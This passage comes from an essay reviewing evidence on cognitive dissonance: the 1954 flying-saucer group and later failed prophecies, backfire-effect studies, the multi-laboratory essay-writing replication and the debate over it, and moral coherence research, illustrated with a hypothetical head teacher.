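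Kelly's evidence that the leaders recanted is also ambiguous. Laughead told *The Saucerian*, "I think maybe it was our spirits that were lifted." Kelly calls this backtracking, but Laughead could equally have been reinterpreting the prophecy to save it. Kelly found no record that either of the Laugheads formally recanted, and he could not trace most of the other members, whose real names are unknown.

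The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, defended the theory in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post on the site QOSHE. They were answering a *New Yorker* article about the controversy and don't mention Kelly. Their main point about the 1954 group is that nobody predicted that belief would always intensify or would stay intensified for ever. They say the original researchers set out precise conditions, and that it is no surprise if people eventually respond to reality. The Harmon-Joneses add that thousands of later experiments support the theory.

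A belief could grow stronger for a week and then fade, and Kelly himself accepts that members kept believing for a few days. But to show that their belief grew stronger, someone would have had to measure it beforehand and not interfere with the group on the night. The clearest change recorded in the book was in how members treated reporters, which has a more ordinary explanation. People who expect to leave the planet that evening have little reason to take calls from newspapers that mock them, and if they are still on Earth the next day, they may want to give their side of the story. A writer for Discover was unconvinced even by the book's version, because it describes a single group that broke up a few weeks after the prophecy failed.

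The Christmas message defended the prophecy, and some members persisted for a few days. Nobody has shown that any of them came to believe more strongly than before. It is harder to say whether the researchers knew this. They recorded the early recruiting in their notes, so they knew about it, but they may have sincerely thought that the recruiting that followed was greater.

### Other dates that passed

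Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden looked for the same effect in *Prophecy Fails Again* (1962), a study of an American Pentecostal group who had gone into underground shelters to wait for a nuclear attack. About a hundred of them stayed for 42 days. As far as Hardyck and Braden could tell, the group met all five of Festinger's conditions, yet its members made no special effort to convert anyone when they came out. Kelly describes the study as finding no enduring conviction either, but Hardyck and Braden report that the members came out with their faith intact, believing that God had been testing them. The researchers suggested that the members may not have needed converts because they had so much support from one another and met so little ridicule outside.

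Robert Balch and colleagues reported in 1983 on a breakaway Baha'i group in the United States that had expected a nuclear war in 1980 to kill a third of humanity in its first hour. After the prediction failed, the group was smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic. But its leader, Leland Jensen, set twenty dates between 1980 and 1995 for Armageddon or for lesser disasters leading up to it. Jensen may have been as convinced as ever, but we can learn little from his new dates about the people who stopped coming to meetings.

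Jehovah's Witnesses have several times expected the world to end. Joseph Zygmunt reviewed their history in 1970, and Richard Singelenberg studied Dutch Witnesses after the prediction for 1975 failed. According to Kelly, both found that failed predictions harmed recruiting.

None of the four studies found the surge of recruiting that Festinger and his colleagues described, but recruiting is only part of their claim. Jon Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, complained that scholars had come to judge Festinger solely by whether believers seek converts after a prophecy fails. That test is too simple because, as the shelter group shows, people can keep a belief without feeling any need to spread it.

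### Do religious groups survive?

Some scholars of religion accept that recruiting rarely surges after a failed prophecy but still think Festinger was right about groups surviving one. J. Gordon Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that outsiders misunderstand prophetic groups because they look only at the prediction. For a member, the date is one part of a large body of belief, which comes with rituals and friendships. A failed date therefore tests all of these, and Melton thought such tests tend to strengthen religious groups. He also found an error in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), which said the Millerites had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Several million people now belong to churches that grew out of the movement.

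Melton drew on Zygmunt's list of ways groups adapt when a prophecy fails. They can say they got the date wrong, blame someone for interfering with the plan, or insist that the prophecy came true, at least in part. Melton thought most groups eventually do the last of these by "spiritualising" the prophecy, which means deciding that the predicted event happened but was invisible.

Melton's main example is the Universal Link, a network of spiritualist groups that began in England in 1961. Its founder, Richard Grave, said a Christ-like visitor had promised to reveal himself "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Members expected something spectacular, but by 26 December nothing had happened. One of them, Nellie Cain of Michigan, wrote that people had taken the words too literally, and a year later she said she saw ample evidence of a great outpouring of cosmic energy.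 Melton noticed no increase in recruiting.

Unlike a claim about invisible energy, a prediction with a new date can later be proved wrong. In 1814 Joanna Southcott, an English prophet aged 64, told her followers that she would bear a holy child called Shiloh. No child appeared, and she died soon afterwards. George Turner, one of her followers, said that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of the movement stayed together. Turner then predicted that Shiloh would return in 1820. When Shiloh didn't, Turner lost his credibility, and leadership passed to a man who postponed the return indefinitely.

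In 1999 the sociologist Lorne Dawson also concluded from a review of the field that many groups survive, though he warned against relying on Martin's group because it had so many researchers in it. Kelly disagrees with both reviewers. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), his study of the wider literature, he argues that a failed prophecy most often ends the group, and that scholars have missed this because of survivorship bias. Groups that last leave far more to study, such as buildings, archives and members to interview, than groups that collapse.

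The bias can be large. Suppose prophecies fail in 100 groups and 30 of the groups survive. If scholars find out about 80 per cent of the survivors but only 20 per cent of the rest, they will know of 24 groups that survived and 14 that didn't. Nearly two-thirds of the groups they know of will be survivors, although only 30 per cent of all the groups survived.

Kelly also re-examined the reviewers' cases. According to Kelly, of the five groups Melton gave as examples of survival, two disintegrated immediately, a third lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. Dawson counted a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, but it was already defunct according to the source he relied on. Both men also counted Martin's group as a survivor.

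The Adventists and the Jehovah's Witnesses did survive, which Kelly explains partly by what their predictions were based on. Groups that base a prediction on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, fare better than those that base it on a leader's private revelations. Believers who miscalculate a date from the Book of Daniel can go on trusting the book, while Martin's followers had no authority other than Martin to fall back on.

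A group that survives may seem more fervent even if no member's belief has grown. Suppose a sect has 100 members, and before the predicted date 60 of them would rate their conviction at 5 out of 10 and the other 40 at 9, for an average of 6.6. If the 60 leave and the 40 don't change their minds, the average rises to 9. A visitor to the smaller sect might well conclude that disappointment had strengthened the members' faith. Researchers would have to follow individual members from before the date until after it, including those who left, to tell the difference.

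### Shaken faith in the laboratory

C. Daniel Batson came closer to doing this in *Rational Processing or Rationalization?* (1975). He asked 50 girls from a church youth programme to declare publicly whether they believed that Jesus was the Son of God. He then gave them an article, presented as a suppressed news report, which said scholars had proved that the New Testament was a fraud. Batson measured their beliefs before and after. The believers who accepted the report as true ended up believing more strongly in Jesus's divinity, while those who rejected it did not.

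This is the best experimental evidence for intensification in the strict sense, and the Harmon-Joneses rely on it in their reply. It also fits Festinger's theory, because a girl who accepts the report still has to ease her discomfort, whereas one who thinks it is fake has already dealt with the problem. But only a minority of the believers accepted the report, so the result depends on a small number of teenagers. Batson could not randomly assign who accepted it, and those who did may have differed from the others to begin with. All the believers had also just declared their faith in front of their friends, and some may have wanted to show that it could withstand an attack. The result is striking, but the study needs to be repeated with a much larger group.

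People don't always strengthen their beliefs when those beliefs come under attack. The Harmon-Joneses cite later research on other responses, including a 2020 paper in which they and Thomas Denson describe people turning their attention to an opponent's wrongdoing.

David Gal and Derek Rucker tested the claim about recruiting in *When in Doubt, Shout!* (2010). In one of three experiments, they asked students to write down their views on testing consumer goods on animals. Some had to write with their non-dominant hand, which makes people less confident in what they have written. These students then put more effort into persuading someone else than the others did. Gal and Rucker found similar results when they made people feel uncertain before asking about their diets, or about their preference for Mac or Windows computers. The effect was stronger when the belief mattered to the person and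 when the listener seemed open-minded, and weaker when people had first had a chance to affirm their values.

Gal and Rucker's participants argued harder because they were less sure, as Festinger would have expected. But the experiments gave them no evidence against the belief itself. A student who writes clumsily with her left hand has learned nothing about animal testing, so someone who has watched a prophecy fail might react differently.

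### Corrections that backfire

In 2010, *When Corrections Fail* reported that contrary evidence could also strengthen political beliefs. The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler gave 130 students a mock news article in which President George W. Bush seemed to imply that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion of 2003. Some versions included a correction, which described an official report that found no such stockpiles. Among conservatives, 64 per cent of those who read the correction agreed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32 per cent of those who did not. Nyhan and Reifler called this a backfire effect, and it soon became a popular explanation of why facts fail to change people's minds.

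The large jump from 32 to 64 per cent involved very few people. If a third of the students were conservative and half of those read the correction, each percentage is based on about 22 students, and seven changed answers would account for the whole difference. Nyhan and Reifler also compared the two groups only afterwards and did not ask for anyone's opinion beforehand. The statement they used allowed for the possibility that Saddam Hussein had hidden or destroyed the weapons just before American troops arrived, so a student could believe the whole correction and still agree with the statement. Such a student would be defending an existing belief rather than strengthening it.

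Nyhan and Reifler's second study, of 197 students, had mixed results. Conservatives as a whole moved towards the correction on a shorter statement about the weapons. But 67 per cent of conservatives who saw a correction to the claim that Bush's tax cuts had raised government revenue agreed with the claim, compared with 36 per cent of those who saw no correction. Correcting a misleading claim about stem-cell research did not backfire among liberals.

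Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then ran a far larger set of tests, published in 2019 as *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They showed participants misleading claims by politicians of both parties, gave some participants a factual correction, and asked everyone how far they agreed with the claim. They chose divisive issues where backfire seemed most likely. They tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people and never found backfire, as Christopher Armitage (2026) recounts in *The Famous Study on Why Facts Don’t Change Minds Failed*. People who read a correction generally moved towards the facts, even when the facts embarrassed their own side.

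The evidence against backfire as a general tendency is now much stronger than the evidence for it. Corrections still don't persuade everyone. A man who is 90 per cent sure of a false claim may read a correction, become 80 per cent sure, and keep repeating the claim. His relatives will probably say that the correction had no effect or strengthened his belief, because they can see that he still disagrees with them but not that he is less sure.

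Nyhan and Reifler later worked with Wood and Porter to test whether correcting a politician's false claims weakens his supporters' loyalty. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), they corrected claims that Donald Trump had made about crime and unemployment during the 2016 election campaign. His supporters' beliefs about the facts became more accurate, but their opinion of him hardly changed.

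### From a prophecy to a moral rule

Martin's prophecy was a factual prediction with a set date. Once 21 December had passed without a flood, nobody could say that the flood had happened or that it was too early to tell. Moral rules seldom come with such a deadline. The head teacher, for example, never named a date by which the number of fights had to fall.

She therefore meets only some of Festinger's five conditions. She is convinced, she has excluded children because of her belief, and she can find other heads who agree with her. But 40 fights a year do not conclusively disprove her forecast. Festinger and his colleagues expected fervour when believers had no other way to resolve the conflict between their belief and the evidence, and she has several. By their account, she is more likely to reinterpret the figures than to become more fervent. A moral code would meet the conditions better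 if its followers had promised something definite, such as a colony that will feed itself within three years or a law that will halve drug deaths by a certain date.

The Laugheads stopped promoting the flood prediction but kept their faith in messages from space. This seems similar to a head teacher who admits that exclusion hasn't reduced fighting but still thinks it just. But the Laugheads' wider belief, like the flood prediction, was a claim about what exists, while the head's belief is about what she ought to do. She might hold to it more or less tightly than the Laugheads held to theirs.

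Experiments on opinions about public policy are closer to her case. In *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock reported three large survey experiments on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, in which some participants read evidence against their own view. They looked for people who moved further away from the evidence and found none, even on the death penalty, which many people judge as a matter of right and wrong. But the participants had only read about a policy in a survey, not spent two years enforcing it on other people's children.

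## How strong is the laboratory evidence for dissonance?

Much of the laboratory evidence for dissonance comes from induced compliance experiments, in which people act against their own opinion, as in the essay studies mentioned earlier.

### From one dollar to an essay

Festinger and James Carlsmith published the most famous dissonance experiment in 1959. Students at Stanford University spent an hour on deliberately dull tasks, such as repeatedly giving wooden pegs a quarter turn. The experimenter then told some of them that his assistant hadn't turned up, and offered to pay them to tell the next participant that the tasks were fun. He paid half of these students $1 and the other half $20, which is more than $200 in today's money. Afterwards an interviewer asked everyone how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The average rating was −0.45 among students who had told no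 lie, −0.05 among those who had lied for $20, and 1.35 among those who had lied for $1.

In Festinger's explanation, a student paid $20 knows he lied for the money, while a student paid $1 has hardly any excuse. He can't take back the lie, but he can decide that turning pegs was quite interesting after all. As Buttlar and colleagues note, psychologists at the time expected a larger reward to change people's opinions more, so the result surprised them.

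The effect of payment had other possible explanations, and in the 1960s researchers began to vary people's freedom to refuse instead. In the usual version, the experimenter asks students to write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The experimenter tells some students that it is up to them whether to write it, and instructs the others to write it. Most students in both groups do. Those who were following instructions can hold the experimenter responsible, but those who agreed freely can't, so the theory predicts that the students with more choice will move further towards the view they argued for.

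Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper reported a careful dissonance experiment in 1983 with 30 students who opposed a ban on alcohol on campus. Ten freely agreed to write in favour of the ban, ten were instructed to write in favour of it, and ten freely wrote against it. The students had stated their views one to three weeks earlier, so Croyle and Cooper could measure how much each student's view changed. Those who had freely agreed to write in favour of the ban changed their views much more than the other two groups.

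Vaidis and colleagues put the size of Croyle and Cooper's effect at *d* = 2.40. The statistic *d* is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by how much individuals within a group typically vary. At 2.40, the average person in one group scores higher than about 99 per cent of the other group. The height difference between men and women is smaller, at roughly 2. In two reviews that pooled many induced-compliance studies, the typical effect was 0.81 and 0.51. Croyle and Cooper's estimate was also very imprecise because each group had only ten people, and the true figure could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.40 to 3.37.

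### Thirty-nine laboratories

Vaidis and colleagues repeated the experiment, with some improvements, in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They recruited 4,898 students and analysed the answers of 3,822. They left out students who had guessed the purpose of the study, were about to leave their university or had an interrupted session, as well as everyone from one laboratory where too many students dropped out.

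Nearly all the laboratories used tuition fees as the topic. Students read that a university committee was considering a substantial increase and had already collected enough arguments against it. Two groups had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of the increase. In the high-choice group, the experimenter told each student that taking part was "completely voluntary", asked if they were willing, and had them sign a form. In the low-choice group, the experimenter just told students to start. A third group also had a free choice, but wrote about other policies the university might look into. Most students had given their opinion of higher fees at least a week before, and all gave it after writing.

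| | For higher fees, high choice | For higher fees, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to refuse (1 to 9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Average shift towards higher fees (9-point scale) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable while writing (1 to 5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

Students in the high-choice group felt freer, by about two points, but this made no detectable difference to their opinions. Opinions shifted by about one point in both groups that argued for higher fees. The results are precise enough to rule out an advantage for the high-choice group of more than about *d* = 0.11, a small fraction of the effect Croyle and Cooper found.

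Arguing for higher fees shifted students' ratings about half a point further toward support than writing about something else did. Even the neutral group moved a little in that direction, perhaps because nearly everyone started so near the bottom of the scale, at an average of about 1.6, that their ratings could hardly move any way but up. No group came to support higher fees, and the students who had argued for them still rated the idea at only about 2.6 out of 9.

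The students who argued for higher fees also felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, as Festinger would have expected. But there was no sign that the discomfort changed their opinions. Among those who wrote in favour under high choice, the students who felt worst supported higher fees least. Perhaps those who changed their minds had eased their discomfort by doing so. Or perhaps the students who hated the idea of higher fees found the essay unpleasant and kept their opinion, while others came up with arguments they found convincing. Vaidis and colleagues call the second possibility self-persuasion and say that their experiment can't rule it out.

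Vaidis and colleagues also corrected a weakness in earlier studies: their main analysis included participants who refused to write the essay or slipped in arguments for their own side. Earlier researchers usually excluded such people, sometimes as many as a fifth of a group. But people with the strongest opinions are the most likely to resist the task and the least likely to change their minds, so excluding them makes attitude change look more common than it is. In this study, excluding them made little difference, though 11 per cent of the high-choice participants asked to argue for higher fees had not followed the instructions. Students who thought higher fees deeply unjust might well have been among them.

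### The dispute over choice

In a 2024 commentary, Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the low-choice group had too much choice. Its average rating of perceived choice was 4.44, near the middle of the scale. If these students felt free enough to experience dissonance, the theory predicts that both groups would change their opinions, as they did.

Several members of the replication team answered the critics in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They compared the rating of how free the low-choice students felt with the ratings in 61 earlier studies. It was higher than usual, but in nine cases the low-choice participants had felt even freer, and the researchers still took their results as support for the theory. The ratings in the new study also varied a lot between students, so many in the low-choice group must have felt they had very little choice.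 If those students had kept their opinions, the low-choice group as a whole should have changed its opinion less than the high-choice group.

In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data by how free each student said she felt, rather than by what the experimenter had told her. Students who argued for higher fees moved towards that view only if they reported feeling very free. According to the Harmon-Joneses' post on QOSHE, a separate reanalysis by David Lishner also linked perceived choice to attitude change.

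This is the best evidence that choice still matters, but Sleegers and colleagues point out an alternative explanation. Suppose one student mildly dislikes higher fees and another detests them. The first doesn't mind writing the essay, feels free and changes attitude a little. The second feels pushed into it and doesn't change attitude at all. Feeling free and changing attitude would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. The experimental comparison avoids this problem because the experimenters assigned students to groups at random. They made students feel about two points freer, but the students' attitudes did not change more as a result. Pauer and colleagues also found that among students who wrote the neutral essay, those who felt freer changed their attitudes less. Sleegers and colleagues say it is unclear how dissonance theory would explain that.

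Both sets of critics suggested that something about modern laboratories could have interfered. People now sign consent forms that stress their freedom to leave, and click "accept" on websites all day, so a reminder that the essay is voluntary may not mean much to them. Sleegers and colleagues think this is possible but note that other researchers were still publishing similar experiments as late as 2019. The Harmon-Joneses also thought that students might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, that the essays were too long, and that a short unrelated task beforehand might have made the fees seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues reply that misplaced blame should also have eliminated the effect of writing the essay. They add that if a short task is enough to prevent dissonance, it is hard to see when anyone would experience it in ordinary life, since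 people have nearly always just been doing something else.

The preprint *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* criticizes the team for not saying whether it tested the procedure before sending it to 39 laboratories. A pilot would have been sensible. But the procedure changed how free students felt, and the essays changed their opinions, so the procedure is unlikely to have failed altogether.

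In their 2026 post, the Harmon-Joneses question the choice to repeat Croyle and Cooper's study, since only one of the two experiments in the 1983 article produced the expected change of attitude. But if the effect appeared in only one of the two experiments, the 1983 article was itself weak evidence for the theory. The Harmon-Joneses add that researchers who expect a replication to fail can unintentionally cause it to fail. However, some of the 39 laboratories had found the effect in the past, and results hardly varied between laboratories. *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods*, a post on the blog Replication Index, makes a similar argument about psychology in general. If small differences in procedure can make an effect disappear, the original studies should often have failed too, yet more than 90 per cent of the results in psychology journals are successes.

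Sleegers and colleagues found 104 earlier studies that had people write essays and varied how much choice they had. The median study had 13.5 people per group, and the largest had 70. A study needs 86 per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.43, which is typical in social psychology. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance, and only two studies had public data.

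With 14 people in each group, the chance of detecting such an effect is just under one in five. Two groups that small have to differ by almost 0.8 standard deviations for the result to be statistically significant. If journals publish mostly significant results, the effects they report from studies this small will be around 0.8 or more, even when the true effect is much smaller. This could explain why one review of the published studies estimated an effect of 0.81 while the replication found almost no effect.

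Sleegers and colleagues agree that they have not disproved cognitive dissonance theory, but they worry that nobody could, because its defenders can explain any result. If a student doesn't change her mind, defenders can say that she blamed her discomfort on something else or decided that fees don't matter. Sleegers and colleagues want researchers to specify in advance when choice should affect attitudes. Another team has set out to specify how culture should change the effect. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance*, a plan for a further analysis of the same data, predicts stronger effects in more individualistic countries and among people who see themselves as more independent of others.

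For now, it seems that being free to refuse either has very little effect on how far people change their minds, or has an effect only under conditions that nobody has yet identified. The Harmon-Joneses rightly note that the replication confirmed the theory's other prediction, that people's opinions shift towards what they have argued, but self-persuasion would produce the same shift.

### Acting against one's own rule

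Unlike the head teacher, the students acted against their beliefs and learned nothing about whether higher fees would work. Even a completely successful replication would have shown people becoming less attached to their original opinion, not defending a moral code, let alone believing in it more strongly.

The experiments would apply to her more directly if she broke her own rule. Suppose a governor asks her to overlook a fight his son got into, and she does. She still believes that every pupil who fights should be excluded, but she has let one off. The theory predicts that she will come to think the rule needn't be so strict, especially if the governor left the decision to her. Judging by the replication, she may soften a little, but no more than if he had ordered her to overlook the fight. Having to justify the exception in a letter to the other boy's parents might soften her further,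 just because she would have to think of good reasons.

The failure to find an effect of choice also means that her having chosen the policy freely is no longer a reason to think the theory fits her especially well. A deputy who excludes pupils only because she tells him to may be just as uneasy about the 40 fights. So much of the older evidence came from very small studies that "thousands of experiments" is a weaker argument for the theory than it sounds.

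But the students who argued against their own views did feel more uncomfortable, so the replication doesn't show that inconsistency has no effect on people. It also doesn't test what happens when events contradict a belief. The evidence on that comes from other studies, such as Batson's experiment with the church youth group, and has to be judged separately.

### Choices, effort and hypocrisy

The preregistered meta-analysis *Vicarious Dissonance* lists two main designs besides induced compliance. One, the free-choice design, goes back to a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm. He asked women to rate household goods, such as a toaster and a coffee maker, and then let them choose one of two items to take home. When they rated the goods again, they tended to like the chosen item more and the rejected one less. Brehm proposed that any good points of the rejected item clash with the decision, so people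 play them down.

In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that people's ratings of two items could move apart after a choice even if their preferences hadn't changed. Suppose a woman's true liking is 7 for a toaster and 5 for a coffee maker, but her ratings vary a little and she first gives both a 6. The researcher offers her these two because they seem equally attractive, and she picks the toaster because she likes it more. Her next ratings are likely to be closer to 7 and 5. If they are exactly 7 and 5, the gap has grown from zero to two, and choosing appears to have caused the change.

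Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate everything twice before they chose. The ratings still moved apart in the expected direction, although these people hadn't yet made a decision to justify. This cast doubt on half a century of studies. Researchers have since avoided the problem, for example by comparing people who choose between the two ratings with people who choose after both. In 2021, Hadar Enisman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of studies that used such methods. It found that choosing does change preferences, with an effect size of about 0.4. The evidence still supports the effect, but it concerns small preferences between similar things. A head who hesitated between exclusion and a counselling scheme might come to think less of counselling once she had decided, before she had any figures.

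Studies of effort justification test whether people value something more because they suffered for it. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had women read obscene words aloud to a male experimenter before they could join a discussion group. When these women heard the group's extremely boring discussion, they rated it more highly than women who had joined more easily. But other researchers have found that people value a reward less when they have to work hard for it. Harmon-Jones (2024) describes these as two research literatures with opposite findings, and tested whether people's sense of control over the outcome matters. A simpler explanation for some of the results is that almost anything seems pleasant straight after something unpleasant. Until we know when effort raises value and when it lowers it, we can't say whether two hard years of excluding pupils would make the head value the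 policy more or less.

The hypocrisy design is closer to everyday moral life. Researchers ask people to argue in public for something they already believe in, then to recall times when they failed to live up to it. Participants often change their behaviour afterwards. If the head gave a speech on treating every fighter alike and then remembered the governor's son, she might apply the rule more strictly. But she would be reacting to her own lapse, not to the number of fights. Buttlar and colleagues recommend this design for future work, along with research on people who care about animals but eat meat. Other researchers have replicated some of that research on meat eating.

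### Other reasons people might change their minds

Daryl Bem proposed the best-known alternative to dissonance in the 1960s. According to his self-perception theory, people often work out what they think as an observer would, from what they do. A student who has just argued for higher fees, with nobody forcing her, may conclude that she can't mind them much, without feeling any discomfort. On this account, the head's belief in exclusion should grow with each pupil she excludes, and a bad year in the log should make no difference. But self-perception works best when people have no clear opinion to begin with, so it fits the first term of the head's successor better than the head's own situation.

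Two versions of dissonance theory focus on how people see themselves. In Aronson's self-consistency account, a clash causes dissonance only when it threatens a person's picture of herself, so a head who prides herself on being fair should feel the bad figures most and defend the rule hardest. In Claude Steele's self-affirmation theory, people mainly want to feel that they are good and capable overall, and don't need to settle every inconsistency. A proud head might then find it easier to admit that exclusion isn't working, because she can remind herself that she is a good teacher or a loyal friend.

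The two theories therefore make opposite predictions about people who think well of themselves. Jeff Stone and Joel Cooper reported in 2003 that both can be right, depending on which strengths people have in mind. Confident people changed their attitudes more after thinking about qualities relevant to what they had done, and less after thinking about unrelated ones. If so, praising the head for her fairness just before she opens the log might make her more defensive, while praising her sense of humour might make her less defensive. But the groups in these studies were small. Stone and Cooper divided 155 people among eight groups, and two of the experiments that Steele published with Thomas Liu in 1983 had about 13 and 6 people per group. These findings need the same kind of large replication as the effect of choice.

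Research on animals could also help to decide between the theories. Cindy Harmon-Jones argues that if animals reduce dissonance, this supports Festinger's original version over those that depend on the self, presumably because animals such as pigeons don't worry about whether they are just. This argument works only if an animal's expectations count as cognitions, and Eddie Harmon-Jones accepts that "cognition" needs a broad definition.

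The Harmon-Joneses' own action-based model explains why dissonance might be useful. Conflicting thoughts make it harder to act, so the discomfort pushes a person who has made a decision to settle the conflict and carry it out. If this is right, the head should be quickest to dismiss the figures on a day when she has to exclude someone, and more willing to take them seriously in the summer holidays, when she is still deciding whether to renew the policy.

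James Tedeschi and others argued instead that people in dissonance experiments are trying to control how others see them. Inconsistent people look unreliable, so participants report opinions that match what they have just done, whether or not they believe them. On this view, the head would defend exclusion in front of the governors but admit her doubts in an anonymous survey. In the 39-laboratory study, students typed their answers into a computer in a cubicle. This reduces the pressure to look consistent but doesn't remove it, because the students knew that researchers would read their answers.

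## How do people make the facts agree with their moral rules?

In May 2015 the Nebraska legislature abolished the death penalty over the governor's veto. Supporters of the ban argued that executions were immoral and did not deter crime. The governor, Pete Ricketts, replied that executions were compatible with Catholic teaching and kept the public safe. Liu and colleagues point out that both sides thought morality and the facts supported their position, so neither had to choose between the two.

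Liu and colleagues explain this by moral coherence, the tendency to believe that what is right also works and that what is wrong also does harm. A person could consistently think the death penalty just but useless, or effective but unjust. But the researchers argue that people find such mixed views uncomfortable, and mostly resolve the conflict by changing what they believe about costs and benefits. Someone who objects to executions on principle therefore comes to believe there are practical reasons against them too.

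Moral coherence is related to cognitive dissonance, but it applies to more people because it requires only a moral opinion, not a commitment or a feeling of responsibility. For example, a taxpayer who has never taught a class but thinks it cruel to exclude children from school would also tend to believe that exclusion doesn't reduce fighting.

### Wrong and useless

Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto published the main evidence in *What Dilemma?* (2013). They used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pushes a large man into its path. Philosophers invented the case to set a moral rule against a good result, but the two conflict only if the man's body would stop the trolley. Liu and Ditto asked people how likely that was. People who thought it wrong to push him made the dilemma easier by changing the facts. They thought the plan was less likely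 to work, and expected the man to suffer more pain, than people who thought pushing him was acceptable.

According to Pacific Standard's *Red ‘Facts,’ Blue ‘Facts’*, Liu and Ditto also surveyed 1,567 visitors to a website run by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. The survey covered the death penalty, the forceful interrogation of suspected terrorists, embryonic stem cell research, and teaching teenagers to use condoms. Conservatives tend to accept the first two and liberals the last two. People rated from 1 to 7 how wrong they thought each policy was, and how wrong it would be even if it achieved its aims. They then estimated its costs and benefits.

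On all four issues, people who thought a policy was wrong in itself expected it to do less good and more harm. The more strongly they thought condom education would be wrong even if it prevented pregnancy and disease, the less effective they thought condoms were, although a condom's effectiveness doesn't depend on whether schools should recommend it. Liu and colleagues report the same pattern for global warming, marijuana, vegetarianism, casual sex and same-sex marriage. For instance, people who thought same-sex marriage was right were more likely to expect that legalising it would help the economy.

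They call the relation strong and consistent, though it was closer among people with strong moral convictions and among those who considered themselves well informed, which doesn't mean they were. The connection with feeling informed could run in either direction. Knowing many facts gives a person more material for a practical argument, but putting together such an argument may also make a person feel knowledgeable.

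The relation was also stronger among conservatives. The law professor Dan Kahan discussed this on the blog of the Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how people fit their beliefs about risk to the values of their group. He noted that Liu and Ditto called the differences modest and found the pattern among liberals too. Kahan thinks the wider evidence favours the view that people on the left and right bend the facts to about the same degree, and he did not see this one result as a reason to change his mind.

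Some psychologists associate firm moral rules with emotion and cost–benefit reasoning with careful thought. Discussing what the survey implied about moral reasoning, Kahan argued that cost–benefit reasoning gives people more room to deceive themselves, because it often depends on disputed evidence and guesses about how others will behave. A head teacher who says only that exclusion is just makes no claim about the number of fights. If she also says it works, she has to decide which schools to compare, how long to wait and what counts as a fight, and she can make each decision in the rule's favour.

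### Did the facts come first?

People might simply be judging policies by their results. Someone who believes that condoms often fail has a reason to oppose teaching teenagers to rely on them. Moral and factual beliefs would then go together in a survey, even if nobody had changed their factual beliefs to fit their moral ones.

There is good evidence that people reason this way. In *When Beliefs Lead to (Im)Moral Action*, Houck, McFarland and colleagues report six studies of how beliefs about whether torture works affect support for it. When people explained their views on torture, they relied more on its effectiveness than on whether it was right in itself. In an experiment from *Health Behaviors Are Moralized When Perceived to Cause Harm*, more than 500 people read about sleeping aids. To test whether beliefs about harm make people treat a habit as a moral matter, the researchers told some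 that using sleeping aids harms other people and told others that it helps other people. Their general conclusion is that people treat health behaviors as moral matters when they think those behaviors cause harm.

Liu and Ditto tried to deal with this by asking whether a policy would be wrong even if it worked. But people may not be able to separate whether a policy is wrong from whether it works. A man who is sure that condoms fail may find it hard to imagine that they work, and may just answer in a way that expresses his disapproval.

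He may also have picked up both beliefs from the same people. *What is right is right* (Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, 2018) describes how Americans choose news and companions that agree with their politics. It cites a 2017 poll in which 92 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans said there was solid evidence of global warming. A listener who hears on the same radio programme that exclusion is cruel and doesn't work may believe both claims without having adjusted either to fit the other.

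Liu and Ditto ran an experiment on the death penalty to find out whether moral views can change factual ones. They measured people's moral and factual beliefs, gave them an essay arguing that the death penalty was either right or wrong in itself, and then measured their beliefs again. Neither version of the essay mentioned deterrence, wrongful executions or any other consequence.

The essays changed people's moral views, and their factual beliefs changed too. People who read the essay against the death penalty came to think the penalty was less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill innocent people. Those who read the essay in favour changed their beliefs in the opposite direction. Neither essay contained evidence about results, so people can't have changed their moral views because they learned that executions do or don't work. A shared source of news can't explain why the two groups'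 beliefs diverged either.

The experiment is the strongest part of Liu and Ditto's case, but nobody seems to have published a direct replication. Several famous findings in this field shrank or disappeared when other researchers repeated them with more people, so this experiment needs to be repeated with a larger sample too.

If the result holds, moral coherence doesn't always help a moral code to survive. The readers' moral opinions changed first, after a single essay. A head teacher who read a powerful essay on the injustice of exclusion might start to doubt that exclusion reduces fighting, even though the log still showed the same 40 fights.

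### Can wrongness be evidence of harm?

The essay experiment doesn't rule out another innocent explanation, which is that people may reasonably treat the wrongness of an act as a sign that it does harm. Many moral rules forbid things that have hurt people in the past, so someone who becomes convinced that a practice is wrong has some reason to expect it to do harm.

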